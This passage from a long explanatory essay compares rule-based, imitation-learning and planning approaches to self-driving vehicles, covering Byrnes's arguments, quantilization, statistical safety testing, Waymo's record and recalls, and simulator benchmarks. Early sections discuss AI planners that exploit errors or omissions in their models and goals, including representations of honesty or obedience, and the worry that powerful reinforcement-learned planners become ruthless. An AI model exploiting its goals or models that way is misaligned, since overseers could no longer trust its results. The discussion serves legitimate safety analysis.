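He also argues that only search can go far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built new sciences, as people have done since 30,000 BC. To do so, the AIs would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would have to depend on results, and that it would eventually outweigh what the AIs had learned from people. Like Cohen and Hutter, he considers imitators much safer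 than long-term planners, but he expects developers to want what only search can provide.

*Foom & Doom 2* uses partly invented numbers to illustrate how much of today's language models' ability comes from imitation. A model might produce a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict human text, and 30% after all later training, including reinforcement learning. Imitation would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increased. Byrnes adds that this could change if developers use much more reinforcement learning.

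One objection in the comments is that people invent things by pursuing goals and mostly don't become ruthless, so a good enough imitator might learn to make discoveries the way people do, with the same restraint. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to learn a subject that nobody has taught it.

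Byrnes proposes a test in the discussion of a follow-up post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Researchers would train a language model on text with no trace of linear algebra, then let it read linear algebra textbooks without any further training. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject. For each word it writes, it has to make sense of the unfamiliar text in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks linear algebra has too many ideas that build on one another to be understood that way. Another participant replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, so the number of layers would limit each step but not the whole process. Byrnes answered that the model would find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. Nobody had run the experiment at the time of the discussion.

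Other commenters questioned whether there are only two explanations. Some suggested that an AI could reason at length, keep its best work and train on that. Byrnes expects the AI's mistakes to build up, though in mathematics a proof checker can remove them. Others suggested that developers could continue to train an AI's character while it learns. Byrnes doubts that good character would survive unlimited learning without human input. He accepts that a safe way to build a powerful planner probably exists, since people combine goals with kindness. But he attributes their kindness to inborn social drives that nobody knows how to program.

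One commenter used the problem of overrated plans to argue against Byrnes. A planner that exploits errors in its own model will fail in the real world, so developers can't build a very capable planner without solving that problem. The solution might also stop the planner from exploiting errors in how it represents honesty or obedience. This argument is plausible for errors that cause visible failures, but less convincing for an omission in the goal, because a planner that exploits the omission still appears successful when judged by that goal.

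Recent results in mathematics have weakened the claim that today's language models stay close to what people already know. An OpenAI model solved ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). These models learned by reinforcement as well as imitation, so their success doesn't show which kind of training gave them the ability. They also answered questions that people had already posed, which is a much smaller achievement than founding new sciences while cut off from the outside world.

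### How well the planners' remedies work

Defenders of planning can reply that a planner doesn't have to maximize anything. It can instead take any plan that satisfies a set of *hard constraints*, which are limits that every acceptable plan must meet. This removes the incentive to sacrifice everything else for a little more speed. But if the planner checks the constraints with a faulty model, it will again favor plans that the model overrates. In the example of 1,000 paths that all pass too close to the worker, a planner that stops at the first path it finds acceptable will keep searching until the model wrongly places one far enough away. The constraints also have to include everything that matters, such as not forcing other drivers to brake.

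A conservative model is a stronger remedy. As long as its predictions cover every possible outcome, the planner cannot find a favorable error, and searching a million plans is as safe as checking one. But if a learned model's predictions omit possible outcomes for even a few plans, a thorough search may find those plans.

Looking only a short way ahead gives errors less time to accumulate, but the planner may miss important later consequences. In experiments described in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead without checking the results succeeded in 23% of episodes. Observing the result and replanning after every step raised this only to 30%, while looking thirty steps ahead without checking gave 36%. With a short horizon, the delivery vehicle could start to cross the junction without predicting that stopped traffic on the far side will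 trap it there.

Developers can also penalize plans whose outcomes are uncertain. A common method is to train several networks and lower a plan's score when they disagree. In one version of the drawer task, with judgments supplied by a program, this raised success from 11 of 20 runs to 10 of 10. With the human judgments, the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. The networks had learned from the same judgments and shared their mistakes, and in some tests the real errors varied up to 2.8 times as much as expected from the networks' disagreement.

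Bakshi and Bose also show how the danger grows with the strength of the search. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the scoring errors across N candidate plans. If the planner chooses at random among the k highest-scoring plans, its real gain can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

σₑ√(N/k − 1).

With 256 candidates, this is σₑ if the planner chooses from the top half and about 16σₑ if it always takes the top plan. To set the strength of the search, the researchers compared the learned scores with the true order of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. The score learned from human judgments turned out to be no guide to the true order, so the planner stopped searching. With planning off, the drawer opened in every run. When the person who had supplied the original judgments ordered the pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because that person's judgments and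 the score had the same blind spots.

Smith and Winkler proposed another correction, which uses Bayesian methods to pull each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. This requires a reasonable idea of how large the errors are. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that only three of the papers it surveyed (6%) used even the simple precaution of planning for unfavorable values to allow for uncertainty in their model.

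### Choosing among ordinary actions

*Quantilization* combines planning with imitation. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives as an example of the danger an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as those of human drivers. It ranks the actions by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it only imitates, and as q shrinks it approaches full optimization.

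No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If ordinary actions cause some harm with probability p, the quantilizer therefore causes it with probability at most

p/q.

If people cause a collision once in a million trips and q is 1%, the bound is one in 10,000. Quantilization also reduces overrating. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the planner picks at random from the tenth that the model rates highest, the model overrates the chosen plan by about 1.75σ on average, compared with 3.2σ for the top-rated plan. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any action may become.

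The guarantee applies to whatever the quantilizer selects as a unit. If it selects ten moves separately, each from the better half of ordinary moves, a sequence can become about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it was among people, so it is better to select whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where the trusted source would come from, and warns that reducing q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

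Byrnes's argument also applies to quantilization. A quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find a plan that people would produce once in a billion attempts, and the bound then allows a billion times the ordinary rate of harm. The method can improve modestly on human behavior with a modest loss of safety, which may be enough for driving but not for inventing new sciences.

Similar methods already help robots. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded actions to propose 100 plans, then used the world model to choose one. The real error was 20.2, lower than at any stage of the long search they tested. *Back on Track* (2026) also searches near the actions of an existing policy, which reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it.

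### A variable missing from the model

Suppose the road crew has cut a trench across the lane. The delivery vehicle's world model represents cars, people, cones and lane markings, but not the depth of the road surface, so it predicts the vehicle will roll straight over the trench.

Most of the remedies fail because the model leaves out the trench. The plan satisfies a hard constraint against collisions because the model contains nothing to hit. A conservative model may allow for every position the worker could reach and still omit the trench. Planning over a shorter horizon doesn't add it. Several networks with the same variables will agree, so a penalty for uncertainty stays low. Comparing predictions with sensor readings would reveal the mistake only when a wheel dropped into the trench.

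Quantilization helps only if its source of ordinary actions responds to the trench. An imitator that works from camera images might have learned to steer around holes, so only 1% of the plans it proposes cross the trench. But if those plans are the shortest, the world model will rank them highest. With q = 1%, the quantilizer could then choose one of them every time without breaking its guarantee.

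Designers can easily leave out such a variable, because the vehicle may perform well without it for months. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that is sufficient for a task from one that is sufficient for safety. A model that predicts progress toward a goal can represent two situations identically even though they differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model can also lose a variable while it runs. In one example, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, leaving the robot too little time to stop.

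### What would change each side's mind

Byrnes has described results that would challenge his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI entirely by reinforcement learning, with no imitation first, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if training went so far that a language model's written reasoning was no longer in any recognizable language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. His proposed test would count against his claim about imitators if a language model taught itself to extend linear algebra, and against the commenters who expect imitation to capture how people make discoveries if it failed.

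The dispute about overrated plans is easier to settle for a particular vehicle. Its developer could stage road works with a dummy worker, let the planner choose among 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidate paths through the same scene, and compare the vehicle's predicted distance from the dummy with the actual distance each time. If the difference grew with the number of candidates, defenders of planning would have to limit the search or improve the model. If it stayed small even at 100,000, and the scenes included hazards that the model's designers had not been told about, defenders of imitation would have much less reason to object to planning on those streets.

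## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

Tests with staged road works show how a planner behaves in those scenes. Engineers disagree about how much such tests can establish when nobody fully understands why the system passed.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views. In the *dependability* view, the people who build and assess a critical component must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so this view puts as little trust as possible in learned components. In the *trustworthiness* view, training, analysis and tests can sometimes justify confidence in a learned component directly. Bloomfield and Rushby favor dependability but treat the two views as ends of a spectrum.

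The best argument for dependability is that people who understand a system know what to expect from it in situations they haven't tested. If engineers know why the delivery vehicle stops for a worker, they can work out where else it will stop. If they have only a list of passed tests, they must hope that new situations resemble the old ones in whatever features the network responds to. A network that responds to the car ahead instead of the worker could pass thousands of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby add in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that feasible testing covers only a fraction of the situations a system will meet.

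Defenders of trustworthiness can reply that a self-driving car needs learned perception to detect its surroundings. Even a planner that engineers fully understand acts on a world model that learned perception helped to build. Requiring near-complete understanding of every critical part would keep all such cars off the road, including any that are safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception makes both views necessary. Tests can also reveal what an analysis left out. For example, the proof of the following-distance rule assumes a braking rate, and a drive on a wet road can show whether the car achieves it.

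### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose each trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This is 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

3/n.

If the delivery vehicle passes 10,000 simulated junctions without a mistake, its failure rate at junctions like those is at most 3 in 10,000. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for this limit from ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving functions, and stress that the test routes must adequately cover the situations the car will meet in use.

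Traffic crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, a developer needs 250 million miles without a death. Showing that it is ten times safer takes 2.5 billion miles without one. Even a car ten times safer than human drivers would have at least one death in 250 million miles, and so fail the first test, about a quarter of the time. The developer couldn't then keep driving until the average looked better, because repeated chances make it easier for a bad car to pass. A test designed from the start to allow one death needs about 395 million miles.

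The target also changes over time. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles.

Aviation sets a far stricter target of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that regulators can certify aircraft because they don't rely on testing alone. They also note that many people want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a standard comparable to aviation's.

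### What evidence of sound design is worth

The 3/n bound uses only the test record. Bayesian inference can also use what assessors knew before the test, but it normally requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, a convenient guess about those probabilities can determine the answer. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then assume the least favorable probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

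Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to self-driving cars. Suppose a developer aims to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and evidence from its design makes an assessor 90% confident that it succeeded. In the least favorable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is barely worse than human drivers.

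The odds that the car is the good one therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the probability of no deaths is 0.99 for the good car and 0.47 for the bad one. A clean record multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or about 2.1, which raises them to about 19 to 1. Without the prior evidence, the test would take 275 million miles at the human death rate in this example. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million, because the calculation also includes the initial doubt.

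Good prior evidence can also make gradual deployment reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, for a system with strong assurance, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A developer could test for a tenth of the hours that a small fleet will run in its first year, then use that year's record to justify a larger fleet.

In a conventional system, the prior confidence comes from design reviews and proofs, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned components can qualify for it. Someone arguing that a system is trustworthy could cite the record of earlier systems that the same developer built in the same way. This record is reasonable evidence while the design stays much the same, but weaker after a major change. The method reduces the testing needed only for people who already have a good reason to trust the system.

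### A new version or a new city

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. A software update can remove one fault and introduce another, and retraining a network may change its behavior in situations the developer wasn't trying to improve. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A developer who followed this strictly and released a new version every month would have to restart the 250 million miles each time.

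Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence from an old version of a car to carry over to a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. The same numbers apply to an unchanged car in a new city.

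Insurers face this problem when they price coverage for a robotaxi company in a city where it has never driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The rate ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. For cities outside the data, the model's 95% intervals were wide (0.2 to 3.9 for Denver and 0.045 to 11.3 for Miami). Its central estimates were also well below the rate observed in any of the four areas, which is another reason not to rely on them.

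Risk can also change within one city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving service that began in parts of San Francisco where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate for the mix of streets it drove on rose to more than 30% above that average.

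### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in August 2026. The company's safety data page gives a more exact total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 100 million more than six months earlier. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

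| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, which makes little statistical difference because those rates come from billions of miles of driving. Errors in the human data could matter more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

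*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The exact figures depend partly on the researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

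Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. A strict defender of dependability has to accept that a system with large learned components achieved this.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. Its total now exceeds 250 million miles, but the 3/n calculation assumes no deaths, constant risk, and roads as dangerous as the national average. Waymo's total combines many software releases, and its mix of roads differs from the national one.

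Newer cities provide even less evidence. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but a car no safer than that driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. By June the distance had grown to 8.6 million miles, which lowers that chance to about 15%. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in it. A car can also have a good average record despite a particular fault, such as the one in construction zones that led to Waymo's June recall.

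Developers must also decide in advance what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo would include his. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Including such crashes prevents the developer from explaining away its own failures, but makes the total a worse measure of faults in the software.

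Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check whether its process works.

### Simulation and its own burden of proof

A simulator can produce more rare emergencies in an afternoon than a fleet meets in a year. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. The most useful simulation is *closed-loop*, meaning that other road users react to the tested car. In a replayed recording, they follow the same paths whatever the car does. Closed-loop simulation is especially important for an imitator, because a replay can't expose compounding error.

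Simulation is very good at exposing bad systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for. Its estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A developer can examine each scenario and reproduce it on a track, so the finding doesn't depend on the simulator being right about everything else.

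It is harder to show that a system is safe. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's road record can't yet provide. However, the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal fatal crashes that the software would cause and a person would avoid.

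Simulated miles can also understate the risk, because a simulator may leave out real hazards. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would give a 3/n bound of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, about one-fortieth of the human rate. But if the simulator contains no trenches, and the car's failure to see trenches causes one death per 100 million miles on real roads, the real rate is at least that high, however long the simulation runs. Because a simulator is a world model, the developer has to add its possible error to the simulated risk, as with a planner's model.

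Developers can check parts of a simulator by comparing its braking distances with track measurements or its drivers' reactions with recorded traffic. They can also compare its crash rates with real ones, but only for common kinds of crash. Checking its death rate this way would require the road miles that simulation was supposed to save. If developers choose between releases by their simulated scores, they may pick the one that benefits most from the simulator's mistakes. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulated driving and Bayesian statistics, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

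### How much each method depends on tests

An assessor has little evidence that a pure imitator is safe apart from its test record. Its resemblance to the demonstrators is a statistical finding, and nobody can inspect a specification to see what it is trying to avoid. Retraining can change any of its behavior, so the assessor has little basis for 99% confidence that the new version is no worse. The developer therefore has to rely heavily on new tests or on the record of earlier versions.

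With a planner, the developer can test predictions and decisions separately. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to split the rate of a hazard into how often a situation arises and how often the system then makes a mistake. Suppose traffic recordings show with 95% confidence that the delivery vehicle meets a worker directing traffic at most once in 1,000 miles. If its model correctly interprets the worker in 3,000 independent staged scenes, its error rate is at most one in 1,000, also with 95% confidence. Together, these results show with at least 90% confidence that the vehicle misinterprets a worker at most once in a million miles. To show this by driving alone, the vehicle would have to travel about 2.3 million miles without such a mistake.

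A developer could test an imitator's actions in the same staged scenes. But with a planner, the developer can also check the model's predictions against recorded traffic, without having it control a vehicle. Those results remain valid if the developer later changes how the agent plans but leaves the model alone. The staged workers still have to resemble real ones, and the calculation covers only this hazard.

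Explicit rules need the fewest tests of their logic when a proof covers it, but their premises still need testing. For the following-distance rule, 3,000 braking trials that all reach 4 m/s² would show that the vehicle falls short less than once in 1,000 stops on roads like those in the trials. A software update that leaves the brakes alone doesn't affect this evidence, but a move to an icy city does. A rule about road workers depends on the vehicle recognizing them. A trained network usually does this, so that part of the vehicle needs much the same testing as an imitator.

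## What each method does in situations nobody foresaw

Tests cover only situations somebody staged or a vehicle happened to meet. Researchers have compared how rules, imitation and planning handle rarer events by running all three through the same simulated traffic, then adding obstacles that seldom appear in the recordings.

### Predicting a driver and driving a car

Many of these comparisons use nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which tests driving programs in two ways. In *open-loop* testing, the program predicts the car's path over the next eight seconds, and its score depends on how closely this matches the human driver's path. The program never controls the car, so its mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next. In *closed-loop* testing, the program drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and has to deal with the results of its own actions. The other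 vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. It usually falls to zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the road.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that programs that did well at predicting a human driver's path (the open-loop test) tended to do badly when they had to drive, and vice versa. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, to predict the human path from the center line of the lane and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. It had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored only 54 when it drove in reacting traffic.

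The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old, had the opposite result, with 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop. It keeps the car on the center line and sets its acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the car should keep. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how gradually the car approaches its target speed. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term reaches 1 and a moving car slows down. The best imitator in the comparison scored 72, five points below this formula.

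In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and so got a very poor open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its errors compounded and it drifted off the road.

The best closed-loop driver, PDM-Closed, scored 92 and was partly a planner. It forecasts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then uses IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane, and simulates four seconds of each. It picks the path that scores best for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, or brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds. The forecast is a simple world model, and the scoring formula is a specification. The IDM rule alone scored 77, so searching over simulated results added 15 points.

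A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a trained network won nuPlan's 2023 competition, but the network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller ignores. The network's changes doubled the open-loop score without affecting how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

Some of the rules' advantage came from the simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that its reacting vehicles also follow a version of IDM, which may unfairly favor a program built on the same assumptions. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those vehicles with more realistic traffic, PDM-Closed and its hybrid lost points and imitators gained. Every program also received a detailed map and the exact position of everything around it, which no real car has.

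### Adding the unexpected

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its score of 92 suggests that ordinary scenes rarely require a lane change. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by altering nuPlan scenes. They placed cones, parked vehicles and crashed cars in the road, and had pedestrians step out as the car approached. In other scenes, they moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The programs had trained only on ordinary recordings. A car that got stuck behind an obstacle scored zero.

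The table combines results from Dauner and colleagues and Hallgarten and colleagues. Both closed-loop columns use reacting traffic.

| Program | Source of its behavior | Open loop | Closed loop, ordinary scenes | Closed loop, interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 82 | 50 | 4 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 83 | 55 | 10 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 54 | 25 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 31 |
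| PDM-Closed | Rules and planning | 42 | 92 | 42 |

No program coped well, but they failed in different ways. In the lane-change scenes, IDM and PDM-Closed never hit anything but never reached the required lane. They stopped behind crashed cars and stayed there. Several imitators caused collisions or drove off the road, and GC-PGP often stopped for no good reason and got stuck. A car that waits forever behind a wreck scores as badly as one that hits it, though the two failures would not be equally bad in a safety case.

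Adding a standard rule for changing lanes helped IDM reach the required lane, which it did in 52% of runs, but also created a new problem, with collisions in 20% of runs. Some of these happened because the rule was based on the assumption that a vehicle approaching quickly from behind would brake.

Planning also caused trouble when the program didn't look far enough ahead. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM with pedestrians who stepped into the road (48 against 66), because it judged possible speeds over only the next two seconds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

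### What later comparisons changed

Learned programs have since caught up in ordinary scenes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists FlowDrive, which imitates human drivers, at 91 when other vehicles replay their recorded movements and 85 when they react. PDM-Closed, the best program of 2023, scores 93 and 92. GIGAFLOW, a purely learned program, now beats it in reacting traffic with a score of 94, but GIGAFLOW learned by reinforcement while driving among copies of itself, without copying people. *CaRL* (2025), another reinforcement learner, is rewarded for completing the route and scores about 91 in both kinds of traffic.

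The largest gain on interPlan came from better rules. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into a new program, RAD, which searches for a new route at every step, considers neighboring lanes and favors paths that end nearer the destination. RAD can also choose from a library of paths that human drivers took. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving on the wrong side. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed and 40 for the team's learned program, which uses a small language model. RAD and the learned program combined scored 74.

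Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes only required a car that could change lanes. That is a fair criticism of the earlier result, which made rules look worse than they need to be. But interPlan had been public for almost two years, so RAD's designers could read which rare events it contained. RAD's score is therefore good evidence that people can write rules for events they know about, but much weaker evidence about events they haven't thought of. Any fixed benchmark has this weakness once developers have seen it. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has already introduced a successor to interPlan with 80 new scenes.

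Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an interPlan score of 57 for a program that first imitates and then trains for reward, which would put a learned program well ahead of PDM-Closed. But it reports 53 for Diffusion Planner, an older imitator, while Le Large and colleagues report 25 for the same program. That 28-point difference is larger than the new program's lead over PDM-Closed.

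All of these programs had perfect information about their surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners without that advantage. Look kept the trained perception of UniAD, a driving system that works from camera images, and replaced only the part that chooses the path. The best of his 16 replacements searched for a route around obstacles and then optimized the car's movement along it. This replacement raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 over 436 scenes in a photorealistic simulator. In scenes with a stationary car, UniAD's own planner hit that car in 31 of 80 runs, and the replacement hit it in 13.

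The replacement planner did no better when another car steered straight at it. Both planners used forecasts from UniAD's perception, and these didn't predict that the other car would turn. A planner relying on them had no reason to move out of the way, however well it searched.

Look's method can also identify the faulty part in some crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the replacement planner completed the route with the same perception, so the original planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could have been perception, planning or both. Researchers therefore couldn't separate the causes in most of the crashes, even in a simulator where they can rerun every scene, and doing so is likely to be harder on a real road.

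### What Waymo's recalls reveal

Waymo's cars are hybrids in regular use, and the company recalled them twice in the spring of 2026. One recall, over flooded roads, affected 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo had to submit, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. It detected water that it might not be able to drive through and slowed down, but kept going.

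The car therefore had some warning but responded wrongly. The filing doesn't identify the method that produced the response, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. A written rule might have required too much certainty before stopping, an imitator might have copied people who slow down for puddles, or a planner might have underestimated the depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA then told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

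NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of event covered by the recall of 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones. In Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned road works. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where people were working.

The filing says that in the Bay Area events the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first would be a fault in perception or the world model. The second could come from a badly ranked rule, a planner with the wrong penalties or a preference that a network learned in training. Waymo again left the cause blank and named no component more specific than the entire driving system.

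Waymo's new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. These changes would help with either fault, so they don't show which one the earlier software had.

These filings provide real examples of two problems that rules, imitation and planning can all have, but they don't show that any of these methods failed. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognize that anything was unusual. On the flooded road, the car detected the danger but didn't stop.

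### How a vehicle might notice that it is out of its depth

A vehicle that detects an unfamiliar situation can slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Each method provides a different warning signal, but any of these signals can fail to appear when it is most needed.

A rule-based vehicle can raise an alarm when no rule applies. Software can check exactly whether a rule applies, but this check doesn't detect rules that give the wrong answer. On interPlan, crashed cars fitted IDM's rule for following the vehicle ahead, so the program kept its distance and waited behind them. The same can happen to the delivery vehicle at the closed lane. If its rule writers forgot about road workers, the rule for red lights still applies, and the vehicle waits without raising an alarm. Broad rules make this failure more likely because they leave fewer situations uncovered.

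An imitating vehicle can treat disagreement between several trained networks as a warning, but the same situation may be missing from all of their training data. If none of the recordings includes a road worker, every network may treat the worker as an ordinary pedestrian and assign a 99% probability to a driver waiting at the red light.

Agreement can be more dangerous when the vehicle is moving. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) tackles a form of the copycat problem in which imitators keep their current speed instead of reacting to the scene. Suppose the light is green and the delivery vehicle is approaching the cones at a steady 30 km/h. Several networks with this problem could all predict that it should continue at that speed. KE:SAI withholds the car's speed during the first stage of training so that the network has to learn from the images first. That may produce better drivers,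 but networks all trained this way could still share other mistakes.

A planning vehicle can watch for errors in its world model's predictions, even when nobody has listed the unusual event in advance. But if the model represents a worker with a raised arm only as an obstacle, it correctly predicts that the worker will still be there a second later. The raised arm produces no error because the model has no variable for it.

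The signal can also come too late. In Look's scenes where another car steers toward the tested vehicle, the forecast seems accurate until that car starts to turn. The tested vehicle then has to notice the error, make a new plan and move before the other car reaches it.

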